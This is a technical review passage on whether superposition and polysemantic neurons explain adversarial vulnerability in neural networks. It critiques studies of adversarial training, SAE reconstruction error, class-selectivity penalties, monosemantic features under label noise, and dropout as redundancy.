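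Features can also overlap without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, tends to make a network use fewer dimensions. In vision transformers with a final width of 384, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to six, and the correlation between the attacks and the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed.

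Real networks don't always arrange classes consistently. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 tended to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a model pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied at random between runs. Shared geometry in the head would therefore poorly explain any attacks that transferred between those networks.

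### Features inside the network

Shi and colleagues criticise the image experiments for defining features by the classification head. Each class counts as one feature, and its direction comes from the final weights. This avoids the errors of a sparse autoencoder, but it leaves out the features in earlier layers, such as fur, wheels and edges. A network with ten classes and a final width of 384 has room to make all the class directions perpendicular, but it may also represent thousands of other features in superposition. The experiments with vision transformers therefore do not show whether attacks exploit overlaps between features earlier in the network.

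Gorton and Lewis looked for signs of this in ResNet18, another image classifier, by counting how many SAE features were active on ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack with many steps raised the average number from 126 to 351. They interpret this as interference that builds up from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. Such a process could also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, because they alter many features related only by their overlap with the target.

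However, a simpler, single-step attack raised the number only to 128 in the last stage. An SAE trained on ordinary images may also use more features to reconstruct any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis did not test random noise of the same size, which would have helped distinguish interference from this effect.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, which is narrower than the suggestion that it might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so interference may matter most in networks with little spare capacity and be secondary in others. The toy experiments support the narrower claim. The vision transformers that stayed vulnerable with little overlap in the head suggest that other weaknesses, or overlaps in earlier layers, also matter.

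### Rotation and polysemantic neurons

Rotating the feature directions can make neurons polysemantic without changing which inputs fool the network, as the earlier example of two perpendicular features showed. The same holds for layers with more features than neurons, because a rotation preserves the angles between feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if a rotation turns the feature directions of one of their classifiers into those of another, the two have the same best attacks. So although superposition forces some neurons to carry several features, it doesn't follow that attackers exploit those polysemantic neurons.

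Comparing the two perpendicular features with two opposite pairs shows how little the feature count reveals:

| Features in a layer with two neurons | Features on each neuron | Largest change in one readout |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, along the axes | 1 | e |
| The same features, rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | e |
| Two opposite pairs, along the axes | 2 | 1.41e |
| The same pairs, rotated by 45 degrees | 4 | 1.41e |

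The second and third layers both have two features per neuron but differ in vulnerability. The third and fourth layers are equally vulnerable, although one has twice as many features per neuron as the other.

The same reasoning applies when only part of a layer is crowded. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, of which 18 carry one feature each and two share five features arranged in a pentagon. The pentagon features are the easiest to attack, so the two polysemantic neurons look like the weak point. After a rotation that mixes all the axes, every neuron can carry all 23 features. The pentagon features are still the easiest to attack, but they are no longer confined to two neurons.

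This means the experiments on input attacks are evidence about crowded layers, not about individual neurons. The compressed layers in the toy networks and vision transformers had no activation function, so one could rotate any of these layers without changing the network's vulnerability.

The rotation argument doesn't cover the hidden units of an MLP block. Elhage and colleagues trained a variant of their toy network with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. Every neuron was monosemantic when each feature was present at least half the time, and polysemantic when each was present 5% to 8% of the time. In such a network, superposition and polysemanticity increase together, so a rise in vulnerability could appear to come from the number of features each neuron responds to, even if the overlap between features caused it.

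A better test would compare neurons within one trained network. For each successful attack, a researcher could restore one hidden neuron at a time to its value on the original input and measure how much of the error disappears. If restoring neurons that represent many features removed more of the error than restoring equally disturbed neurons that represent few, this would be evidence that attacks work through polysemantic neurons.

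## Whether adversarial training reduces the number of features

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that if small input changes cause errors because a network's features overlap, a network that resists such changes should have less overlap. They also expected robust networks to perform worse overall, because such networks would have to represent fewer features. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which alters inputs throughout training to cause errors and trains the network to give the right output anyway.

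In toy networks, adversarial training reduces the number of features, at least over part of the range tested. The evidence from image classifiers conflicts, and in some layers the number seems to rise.

### Adversarial training in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training, using the best possible attack on a randomly chosen feature. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

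Gorton and Lewis ran a fuller experiment on their networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They limited attacks to 10% of the input's size and trained each network to minimise

loss = 0.5 × error on the original input + 0.5 × error on the attacked input

The resulting networks were less vulnerable than standard ones trained on equally sparse data, and they had fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis examined one pair of networks closely and found that the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network.

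Shorter feature directions could explain both results. If adversarial training shortened every direction by 29%, features per dimension and interference would both fall by about half, even if the network still represented the same features at the same angles. Gorton and Lewis found that robust and standard networks arranged their features in very similar ways, which uniform shortening would also produce. Showing that features have disappeared therefore requires counting them.

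### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, compared how many features robust and standard networks of the same size dropped, counting a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. In the first experiment, all 100 features were alike, and the robust networks dropped more of them at all four sparsity levels tested, so shorter directions can't be the whole explanation.

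The four sparsity levels, at which each feature was absent from 78% to 90% of inputs, came from the range where Elimadi had found a consistent difference between adversarially trained and normally trained networks. Both kinds of network dropped most features when each was absent from 70% of inputs or fewer, and kept all of them when each was absent from at least 98%. Sparser data produces more superposition, so adversarial training removed no features from the networks with the most superposition.

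The second experiment tested which features a robust network drops. An influential account of adversarial examples distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. Non-robust features help predict the right answer on ordinary inputs, but small changes can easily disrupt them. Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0, and labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network dropped none when features were absent 88% or 90% of the time.

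The scaling largely determines this result. Error is squared, so failing to recover a strong feature adds (6.0 / 0.2)², or 900, times as much error as failing to recover a weak one. All 70 weak features together account for about 0.3% of the error of a network that recovers nothing.

The attacks were also far larger than the weak features. A rough calculation from the published recipe for the data gives an average input size of about 9 to 14, which allowed attacks of about 0.9 to 1.4. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so these attacks were several times larger than needed to erase or fake one. A strong feature was at least 4.7 when present, more than three times the largest of these attacks.

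The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training discards features that are easy to overwhelm and that barely raise the training loss when dropped. The non-robust features of image classifiers are different, because they can be very useful for choosing the right class. A better test would give errors on weak features 900 times the weight, so that the features were still easy to attack but dropping one raised the loss as much as dropping a strong one.

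It is also unclear whether superposition contributes to the loss of the weak features. A feature that an attack can overwhelm may not be worth representing even if it has its own neuron. Repeating the experiment with 100 hidden units, enough for every feature, would show whether adversarial training drops the same 70 features when none of them has to overlap. The robust networks still had superposition, since the 30 features they kept had to share 20 dimensions.

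### An error in the interference formula

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the kept ones did, and argues that this is one reason for dropping them. The printed formula can't support that comparison. It builds a table of overlaps from

G = WWᵀ

where W has 20 rows, one for each hidden unit, and 100 columns, one for each feature. G is therefore a 20 × 20 table of overlaps between hidden units. Adding up a row gives a total for one hidden unit, but the paper then averages these totals over kept and dropped features. The overlaps between features are in WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The text refers to the interference of each column, so the calculation may have used the right table and only the formula may be wrong.

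Even with the right table, the totals would be hard to interpret. They add positive and negative overlaps, so a feature with overlaps of 0.8 and −0.8 gets a total of zero, although an attacker could exploit both. Elimadi also normalised the weights first. If this scaled every direction to a length of 1, it enlarged the tiny remnant of each dropped feature's direction at least a hundredfold, and the overlaps of those features may mean little. The counts of dropped features don't depend on this formula.

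### Reconstruction error in robust image classifiers

Researchers can't read the true features of an image classifier from its weights, so Gorton and Lewis used the accuracy of SAE reconstructions as an indirect measure. They used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training attacks were limited to a total size of 0, 1, 3 or 5, where 0 means standard training. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of the network's four stages and allowed each SAE to use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

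Gorton and Lewis take the SAE's lower error as a sign of less superposition. If a layer represents more features, an SAE has more to learn, more features are likely to be active on each image, and the SAE is more likely to confuse one with another. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any other change to the network that would lower the error. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested the alternatives.

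One alternative is a change in how the activations vary. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model, explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but left 33% unexplained outside a single dominant direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total error ≈ (1 − w) × error in all other directions

Suppose an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly but misses 20% of the remaining variance. If the dominant direction accounts for 50% of the variance, the total error is 10%, and if it accounts for 60%, the error is 8%. Adversarial training could therefore lower the error by making one direction more dominant, without removing a feature. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training their SAEs, but this leaves the correlations between channels intact, so a dominant direction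 could remain. It is unknown whether robust versions of ResNet-18 have one.

Adversarial training might also make features cleaner without reducing their number. *Feature Purification* (2020), by Allen-Zhu and Li, argues that adversarial training purifies a network's features. In its experiments, features from robust image classifiers could reconstruct images more sparsely than features from standard classifiers. Such features might be easier for an SAE to learn even if there were just as many of them.

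### Reconstruction error in GPT-2

A later experiment on a language model makes it possible to compare some of these explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one normally and six with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. SAEs with 12,288 features then reconstructed activations from one of the later layers of each model. The table lists the models from least to most robust. The last column, the participation ratio, measures how many directions share the variance. It would be 768 if all directions had equal variance and 1 if a single direction held all of it.

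| Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | SAE features active on a naming task | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.642 (standard) | 1.153 | 1,601 | 3.815 |
| 0.655 | 1.132 | 1,483 | 3.689 |
| 0.556 | 1.128 | 1,408 | 3.695 |
| 0.495 | 1.124 | 1,371 | 3.681 |
| 0.494 | 1.143 | 1,370 | 3.782 |
| 0.413 | 1.130 | 1,266 | 3.732 |
| 0.362 | 1.126 | 1,182 | 3.716 |

All six robust models had a lower SAE error than the standard one, as in ResNet-18, but the error didn't fall steadily as robustness increased. Two models with almost identical robustness had errors of 1.124 and 1.143, a gap about 70% as large as the one between the standard model and the most robust one. Among the six robust models, the error has a correlation of only 0.17 with the rise in loss under attack, but 0.85 with the participation ratio (both calculated here from the table). Six models are too few to be sure, but the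 pattern suggests that SAE error partly reflects how evenly the variance is spread, which makes it a doubtful measure of superposition.

On the naming task, which was to complete a sentence with the correct name, the number of active features fell at every step, by 26% in total. This fits the prediction better, but the figure covers only the features active on this task. The SAEs for both the standard model and the most robust one used practically all of their 12,288 features somewhere in the text, with an average of 32 active on each token.

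### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction more widely, using effective features, their entropy-based count of how many features share a layer's activity. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes from two to ten. They also varied network size, from 8 to 512 hidden units in simple MLPs, from 8 to 64 filters in simple convolutional networks, and from a quarter to twice the usual width in ResNet-18.

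They trained each network against attacks of several sizes and fitted a straight line to the number of effective features. The slope is the change in that number per unit of attack size, divided by the number in the standard network. For example, if the number doubles as the attack size rises from 0 to 0.3, the slope is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. They tested three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
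|---|---|
| Adversarial training always reduces the number of features | Rejected, because some slopes were positive |
| Harder tasks shift the effect towards reduction | Supported: the slope fell by 0.745 for each step from two to three, five and ten classes |
| Larger networks shift the effect towards expansion | Supported: the slope rose with the logarithm of network size, by 0.220 per unit in networks with one hidden layer and by 31.0 in ResNet-18 |

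Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, up to doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. With three classes, the number often rose under weak attacks and fell under stronger ones. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simple datasets, gave lower slopes than MNIST. Among networks with one hidden layer, the smallest lost features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

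Bereska and colleagues explain these results with two regimes. In the "abundance" regime, a network has more capacity than its task needs and can add features that help it resist attacks. In the "scarcity" regime, it has too little capacity and must drop some features. They acknowledge that several patterns don't fit this explanation neatly. For instance, MLPs sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the evidence from MLPs was weaker than that from convolutional networks.

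In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and raised it up to fourfold in the late layers. When the network was a quarter of its usual width, the number no longer rose in the late layers.

The ResNet-18 slopes are puzzlingly large. They approach 80 in the widest network, which would mean a 25-fold increase over the stated range of attack sizes, 0 to 0.3. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were probably much smaller than stated, because they took ten steps of 2/255 each, which can change a pixel by at most 0.08. With a limit of 8/255, a common choice for this dataset, a fourfold increase would give a slope of about 96. The direction of the effect would be the same, but one can't compare these slopes with those from MNIST.

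### Whether the increase is real

A rise in effective features doesn't have to mean that the network has learned new ones, because the measure also rises when existing features share the activity more evenly. The SAEs could have affected the counts too. Their training loss was

squared reconstruction error + 0.1 × total feature activity

If adversarial training doubled the size of a layer's activations, the error term would grow fourfold and the penalty term only twofold, so the penalty would be half as strong relative to the error. A weaker penalty lets an SAE use more features, as Bereska and colleagues found in their tests of SAE size. They don't describe rescaling the activations to prevent this.

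They also fitted each slope to measurements on both ordinary and attacked images, using the same attacks as in training. Networks trained against stronger attacks were therefore also measured under stronger attacks. Some of the increase could come from the test images, because attacked images can activate many more SAE features than ordinary ones, as Gorton and Lewis found in the last stage of ResNet-18. The gap between ordinary and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

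The number of features may also have decreased because some networks failed to learn the task. This could happen to a network with eight hidden units that has to distinguish ten classes while training against strong attacks, and it would then have few features for reasons unrelated to robustness. The paper gives no figures for accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how robust each network became.

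### Conflicting results from ResNet-18

The two studies of ResNet-18 seem to disagree about the late layers, where Gorton and Lewis infer less superposition and Bereska and colleagues report more effective features. But the experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, ten classes |
| Width | One width | A quarter to twice the usual width |
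| Limit on attacks | Total change to the image | Change to each pixel |
| SAE size | 8 times the layer's width | 4 times the layer's width |
| SAE activity | Mostly a fixed number of active features | Penalty on total activity |
| Measure | Reconstruction error | Effective features |
| Early layers | Lower error | Up to 50% fewer |
| Late layers | Lower error | Up to four times as many |

The difference in datasets could explain the conflicting results. Distinguishing 1,000 classes demands much more of ResNet-18 than distinguishing ten, so the ImageNet networks may be in the scarcity regime and the CIFAR-10 networks in the abundance regime. Nobody predicted this, though, and neither study measured the same network on both tasks.

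The network's width is uncertain. Gorton and Lewis report widths of 256 to 2,048 channels across the four stages, but Stevinson and colleagues report a final width of 512 for an ImageNet ResNet-18. The larger figures match ResNet-50, so either Gorton and Lewis's description is wrong or their experiment used a different network.

The two measures can also give conflicting results for a single network. Suppose one layer represents 100 features, with one active on each image, and another represents 20, with ten active on each image. An SAE that can use eight features per image could reconstruct the first layer perfectly but would miss at least two features in the second, so the first layer would have the lower error despite having five times as many features. Adversarial training could likewise increase the total number of features in a late layer while reducing the number active on each image,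 in which case both studies would be right.

The robust ImageNet networks are publicly available, so researchers could resolve much of this by calculating both measures for the same layers with the same SAEs. They could then repeat the comparison on networks trained to distinguish only ten of the 1,000 classes.

### Greater robustness with more features

If the increases that Bereska and colleagues found are real, and those networks did become more robust, robustness doesn't require fewer features. This would contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not the narrower claim that overlap makes a layer more vulnerable, all else being equal.

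The earlier formula for evenly spread features shows how both could be true. The largest shift in one readout is e√(n/m), where e is the size of the attacker's change to the features and n/m is the number of features per dimension. An attacker of an image classifier controls only the pixels, so e depends on how strongly the earlier layers respond to small pixel changes. If adversarial training halved e, a late layer could have four times as many features without increasing the largest shift. The pattern in ResNet-18 fits this account, with fewer features in the early layers and more in the late ones, but nobody has measured e in these networks.

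A better arrangement of features could also make a network more robust. Gorton and Lewis found that their robust toy networks were often less vulnerable than the number of features per dimension would predict. They suggest that some patterns of overlap are safer than others. Extra features might even increase robustness directly, if several carry the same information and an attacker has to change them all.

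In any of these cases, the number of features in a layer would be a poor guide to which of two networks is easier to fool. A fall in superposition after adversarial training wouldn't show that superposition had caused the vulnerability, because the training could make the network robust and remove weak features through separate mechanisms. Testing whether it did requires changing the overlap between features directly and then measuring robustness, which Gorton and Lewis could do only in toy networks.

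None of these studies counted the features on individual neurons in a trained classifier or language model. In the late layers of ResNet-18, the average number of effective features per neuron rose along with the total, because the number of neurons stayed the same. That average doesn't show whether the most polysemantic neurons gained features, or whether changing those neurons would have a larger effect on the output.

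## Training networks to mix or separate features

Adversarial training can change how a network arranges its features, but only as a side effect. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks to have more or less specialised neurons, then measured accuracy or robustness. Image classifiers with less specialised neurons were more robust to natural corruptions such as blur, while those with more specialised neurons were more robust to gradient-based attacks. Dropout favours spreading each feature over several neurons, which protects the network against losing one. Most of these experiments measured specialisation indirectly, so they don't show that the number of features per neuron caused the differences.

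### Class selectivity as a training target

Class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the others, is differentiable, so training can raise or lower it directly. Leavitt and Morcos did this in 2020 by minimising

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. The average is taken over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, so wide layers don't dominate it. Each neuron here is a channel of a convolutional network. The average excludes the final layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs.

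Ordinary training produced more selectivity than the networks needed. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

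A network could reduce the penalty by rotating its features off the neuron axes, which would make each neuron less selective without changing what the layer represents. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by comparing networks with a measure that rotations, stretches and shifts don't affect. The penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, at all but the weakest penalty in ResNet18. The penalty therefore changed what the layers represent as well as how features line up with neurons. Any effect on robustness to input changes must come from the change in what the layers represent, because rotation alone can't alter a network's response to its inputs.

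### Natural corruptions and gradient-based attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested such networks on two kinds of altered image. The first was a version of Tiny ImageNet with 15 kinds of natural corruption at five levels of severity. With α at −2, average accuracy on these images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved for all 15 kinds of corruption. Rewarding selectivity either had no effect on accuracy or lowered it.

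Part of this gain could reflect better accuracy on all images. To check, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*. Penalising selectivity improved this ratio for 12 of the 15 corruptions on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of the 19 on CIFAR-10, so general accuracy doesn't explain most of the effect.

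Gradient-based attacks reversed the pattern. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with more selective neurons kept more of their accuracy as single-step attacks and projected gradient descent grew stronger. The ordering was clear in ResNet18 and ResNet50 but less consistent among the most selective versions of ResNet20, which were already inaccurate on clean images. They also found that the selective networks' advantage didn't come entirely from giving the attacker misleading gradients, which is the only way some defences work.

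The relationship also held when networks were trained for robustness and their selectivity was then measured. AugMix, a training method that improves robustness to corruptions, lowered average selectivity about as much as setting α between −0.1 and −0.2. Adversarial training raised selectivity, and stronger attacks during training raised it further. Neither penalising nor rewarding selectivity made a noticeable difference to performance on a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

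### The dimensionality explanation

Leavitt and Morcos attribute the split to how evenly each neuron's sensitivity to input changes is spread across images. They measured how strongly a small change to each of many images could change a neuron's activation, then divided the standard deviation of these sensitivities by their mean. A neuron with sensitivities of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images would score 0, while one with 0, 0, 0 and 4 would score 1.73. Neurons in selective networks generally scored higher. On any given image, an attacker can therefore easily change the activations of most neurons in an unselective network but only some in a selective one.

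Less selective networks also used more dimensions in their early layers. Leavitt and Morcos measured this by counting the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) needed to account for 95% of the variance. They did the same for the change in activations when an image was altered. The change spread over more dimensions in less selective networks, and attacks spread it over many more dimensions than natural corruptions did. They suggest that attacks target the dimensions the network uses to classify, while much of the change from a natural corruption falls outside those dimensions.

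This account fits the attacks better than the corruptions. Corruptions also spread over more dimensions in the less selective networks, yet those networks were more robust to them, so dimensionality alone can't determine robustness. The less selective networks also had a larger Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each pixel, which should make them more sensitive to small random changes as well as to attacks. Natural corruptions are probably too large or too structured for the Jacobian to predict their effects. Leavitt and Morcos did not vary dimensionality separately from selectivity, so they haven't established that it caused the less selective networks to be more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

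### Selectivity is not monosemanticity

Class selectivity is an imperfect measure of monosemanticity, as the earlier examples of neurons for grass and for pillows and lamps showed. The index also depends on a neuron's baseline activation. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, so its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.5. Adding 4 to every activation lowers the index to (7 − 5) / (7 + 5), or 0.17, although the neuron still detects the same thing and the next layer can subtract the extra 4.

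A penalty on selectivity could therefore raise baselines without adding features to any neuron. A higher baseline alone would not affect the comparison with ordinary networks. But raising the baseline also lets through weak signals that the ReLU used to remove, and these would appear in the comparison as a real change in what the layer represents.

Groups of neurons can also become more influential while each neuron's selectivity stays the same. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the neurons of vision transformers on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. They scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how unevenly its activity was spread over 100 classes. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty. A neuron that responded equally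 to 34 classes and not at all to the rest would score about the same.

Ranka and colleagues then took the 16 neurons most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another. In ordinary networks, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random neurons. Under the strongest penalty, the ratio rose to 2.79, although the score for individual neurons was almost the same as in ordinary networks.

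The evidence for this increase is limited. Each setting had only three training runs, and a comparison between runs gave a p-value of 0.082. The much stronger significance that the paper emphasises comes from treating 20 classes in each run as independent. The monosemanticity score is also based on classes, so it could miss changes in features such as textures. Ranka and colleagues report that 11% fewer SAE features were active, but their averages of over 1,000 active features don't fit the SAE they describe, which allows only 32.

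### Monosemantic features and noisy data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Interpretability* that monosemantic features are more robust than polysemantic ones. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. They used two methods to make features more monosemantic. The first, non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), adds a ReLU to the output features during SimCLR training, so that each feature responds mostly to one class. The second fits an SAE to the trained baseline network.

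Zhang and colleagues froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier on it after replacing some of the training labels at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Dataset | Labels replaced | SimCLR | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50% | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
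| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 49.9 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7 | 39.1 | 44.9 |

A network can still learn when 90% of labels are replaced because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes. Within each class, the correct label appears on 10% of images, while each wrong label appears on less than 1%.

The monosemantic features also did better when the test images contained random noise or came from a different source, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise. The main experiments did not include gradient-based attacks, so they don't test the finding that selective networks resist such attacks.

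Monosemanticity itself probably did not produce these gains. Rotating the NCL features would make each dimension polysemantic, but ordinary gradient descent would rotate the classifier's weights to match and arrive at the same predictions. Some optimisers treat each axis separately, so the match would not always be exact, but most of the gain would still have to come from something that rotation preserves, such as the distances between images in feature space. Both methods changed these distances as well as the alignment of features with neurons.

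Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about two concepts of strengths x₁ and x₂, where the correct class is whichever is stronger. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. They measure how well a feature separates the classes by

J = |difference between the class averages| / (σ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. They prove that wrong labels reduce J proportionally more for the polysemantic feature, and that it has the lower J once at least a quarter of labels are wrong.

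However, J depends on the feature's units. Doubling a feature doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, which halves J, so the point where the two features' J values cross is arbitrary. A low J also doesn't mean poor classification here. The sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct class, and a classifier with enough data could learn this almost perfectly as long as fewer than half the labels were wrong. A classifier that used only x₁ could be right at most about three-quarters of the time.

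A larger toy experiment, with 40 concepts in 20 dimensions, gave better support. Monosemantic features did worse than polysemantic ones on clean data but better when 90% of labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy, a pattern the theorem doesn't explain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety training can erode when developers fine-tune it for a new task. Standard fine-tuning on a sentiment task raised its score for harmful responses from 4.83 to 7.90. A version with ReLUs inside the update lowered the score to 3.53 and was slightly more accurate on the task. On a dataset of general instructions, the two versions had almost the same harm score, 6.12 and 6.04. The link to monosemanticity is indirect because the researchers measured how sparse the updates were, not how many features each neuron encoded.

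### Penalising monosemantic neurons

Some evidence suggests that larger language models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, therefore tried suppressing such neurons during training to see whether performance would improve. They scored each activation z by its distance from the neuron's average:

score = (z − average)² / variance

The method penalised the top 2% of scores in two middle layers of Pythia models. These are average accuracies on three multiple-choice tests without worked examples in the prompt, calculated from the paper's results:

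| Model | Standard training | With dropout | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |

With five worked examples in the prompt, the penalty's advantage over standard training ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Gains this small could be partly due to chance, since each test has only one or two thousand questions. On one test, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues also trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps, and they measured accuracy rather than robustness.

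The score also doesn't measure how many features a neuron responds to. If a neuron's activation is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is (1 − p) / p. A monosemantic neuron that responds to one feature in 10% of inputs scores 9. A neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each in a different 1% of inputs, scores 49. The penalty would be larger for the polysemantic neuron because it is active less often. Wang and colleagues found high scores for known monosemantic neurons when their features were present, but this doesn't rule out high scores for polysemantic neurons that are rarely active.

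The paper is also unclear about what counts as a neuron. It reports 5,242,880 neurons for one layer of the largest model, which is the layer's 2,560 coordinates multiplied by 2,048 text positions. The 2% therefore seems to refer to activations at particular positions rather than to whole neurons.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had already disputed the claim behind suppressing monosemantic neurons, that larger models are less monosemantic. They estimated monosemanticity from weights and biases, and found that Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The GPT-2 family showed no consistent trend with size. Wang and colleagues later used their own score and reported that monosemanticity declined with size across six Pythia models, so the trend may depend on the measure.

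Yan and colleagues favour encouraging monosemanticity instead. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people prefer, and improved its results by adding a term that makes activations for different inputs less alike. But rotating a layer leaves the similarity between its activation vectors unchanged, so the added term has the same value for monosemantic neurons as for a rotated, polysemantic version of the same layer. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, describes the choice between encouraging and inhibiting monosemanticity as unsettled.

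### Dropout and redundancy

The case for mixing is more direct when the perturbation is the loss of neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise in a communication channel. Suppose each layer can carry an amount of information C and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons. A code with no redundancy loses that fraction again at every layer, leaving

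C(1 − D)ᴺ

after N layers. If the network uses an error-correcting code, later neurons can restore what dropout erased, and about C(1 − D) can pass through any number of layers. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, 11% of the capacity survives without error correction and 80% with it.

Redundancy doesn't strictly require polysemantic neurons. A network could protect two features, a and b, by giving each of them two neurons of its own, for four in total. But three neurons carrying a, b and a + b would also survive the loss of any one, because the other two determine both features. The third neuron is polysemantic and saves space. (Later layers would also have to work out which neuron was missing, since an activation of zero can be genuine.)

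Marshall and Kirchner found that a deep network trained with dropout could avoid the exponential loss of information. In an image network, higher dropout concentrated activation variance in fewer directions, which they interpret as redundancy. These measurements describe whole layers, so the claim that individual neurons took on more features is an inference. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) extends the argument to large language models and argues that features spread across neurons should make a model robust to dropout.

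A layer can spread its features across more neurons without representing more features. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three small logic problems at once and found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half. The number fell steadily as dropout increased, and the narrowest networks were affected most. One would expect this if each feature needs several neurons to survive dropout and a narrow layer has little room for copies.

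Dropout can reduce the number of features a layer holds while making its neurons polysemantic. For example, a hypothetical layer of 12 neurons might hold 12 features without dropout, each using one neuron. With dropout, it might hold six features that use four neurons each. That makes 24 connections between features and neurons, or two features per neuron.

In the experiment by Bereska and colleagues, accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks failed to learn them, rather than because redundant copies of other features replaced them.

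### Which perturbations favour mixing

Mixing features helps a network withstand the loss of a neuron only if other neurons carry the same features. For gradient-based attacks, the evidence favours separating features, although Leavitt and Morcos separated classes, not features in general.

It is less clear whether mixing or separating features helps with random noise in the input. Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks did better on every kind of corruption in Tiny ImageNet, including several kinds of noise. Zhang and colleagues found that features more specific to one class did better on noisy images. Both studies used an 18-layer ResNet, and features that respond mostly to one class would also score high on the selectivity index, so the results seem to conflict.

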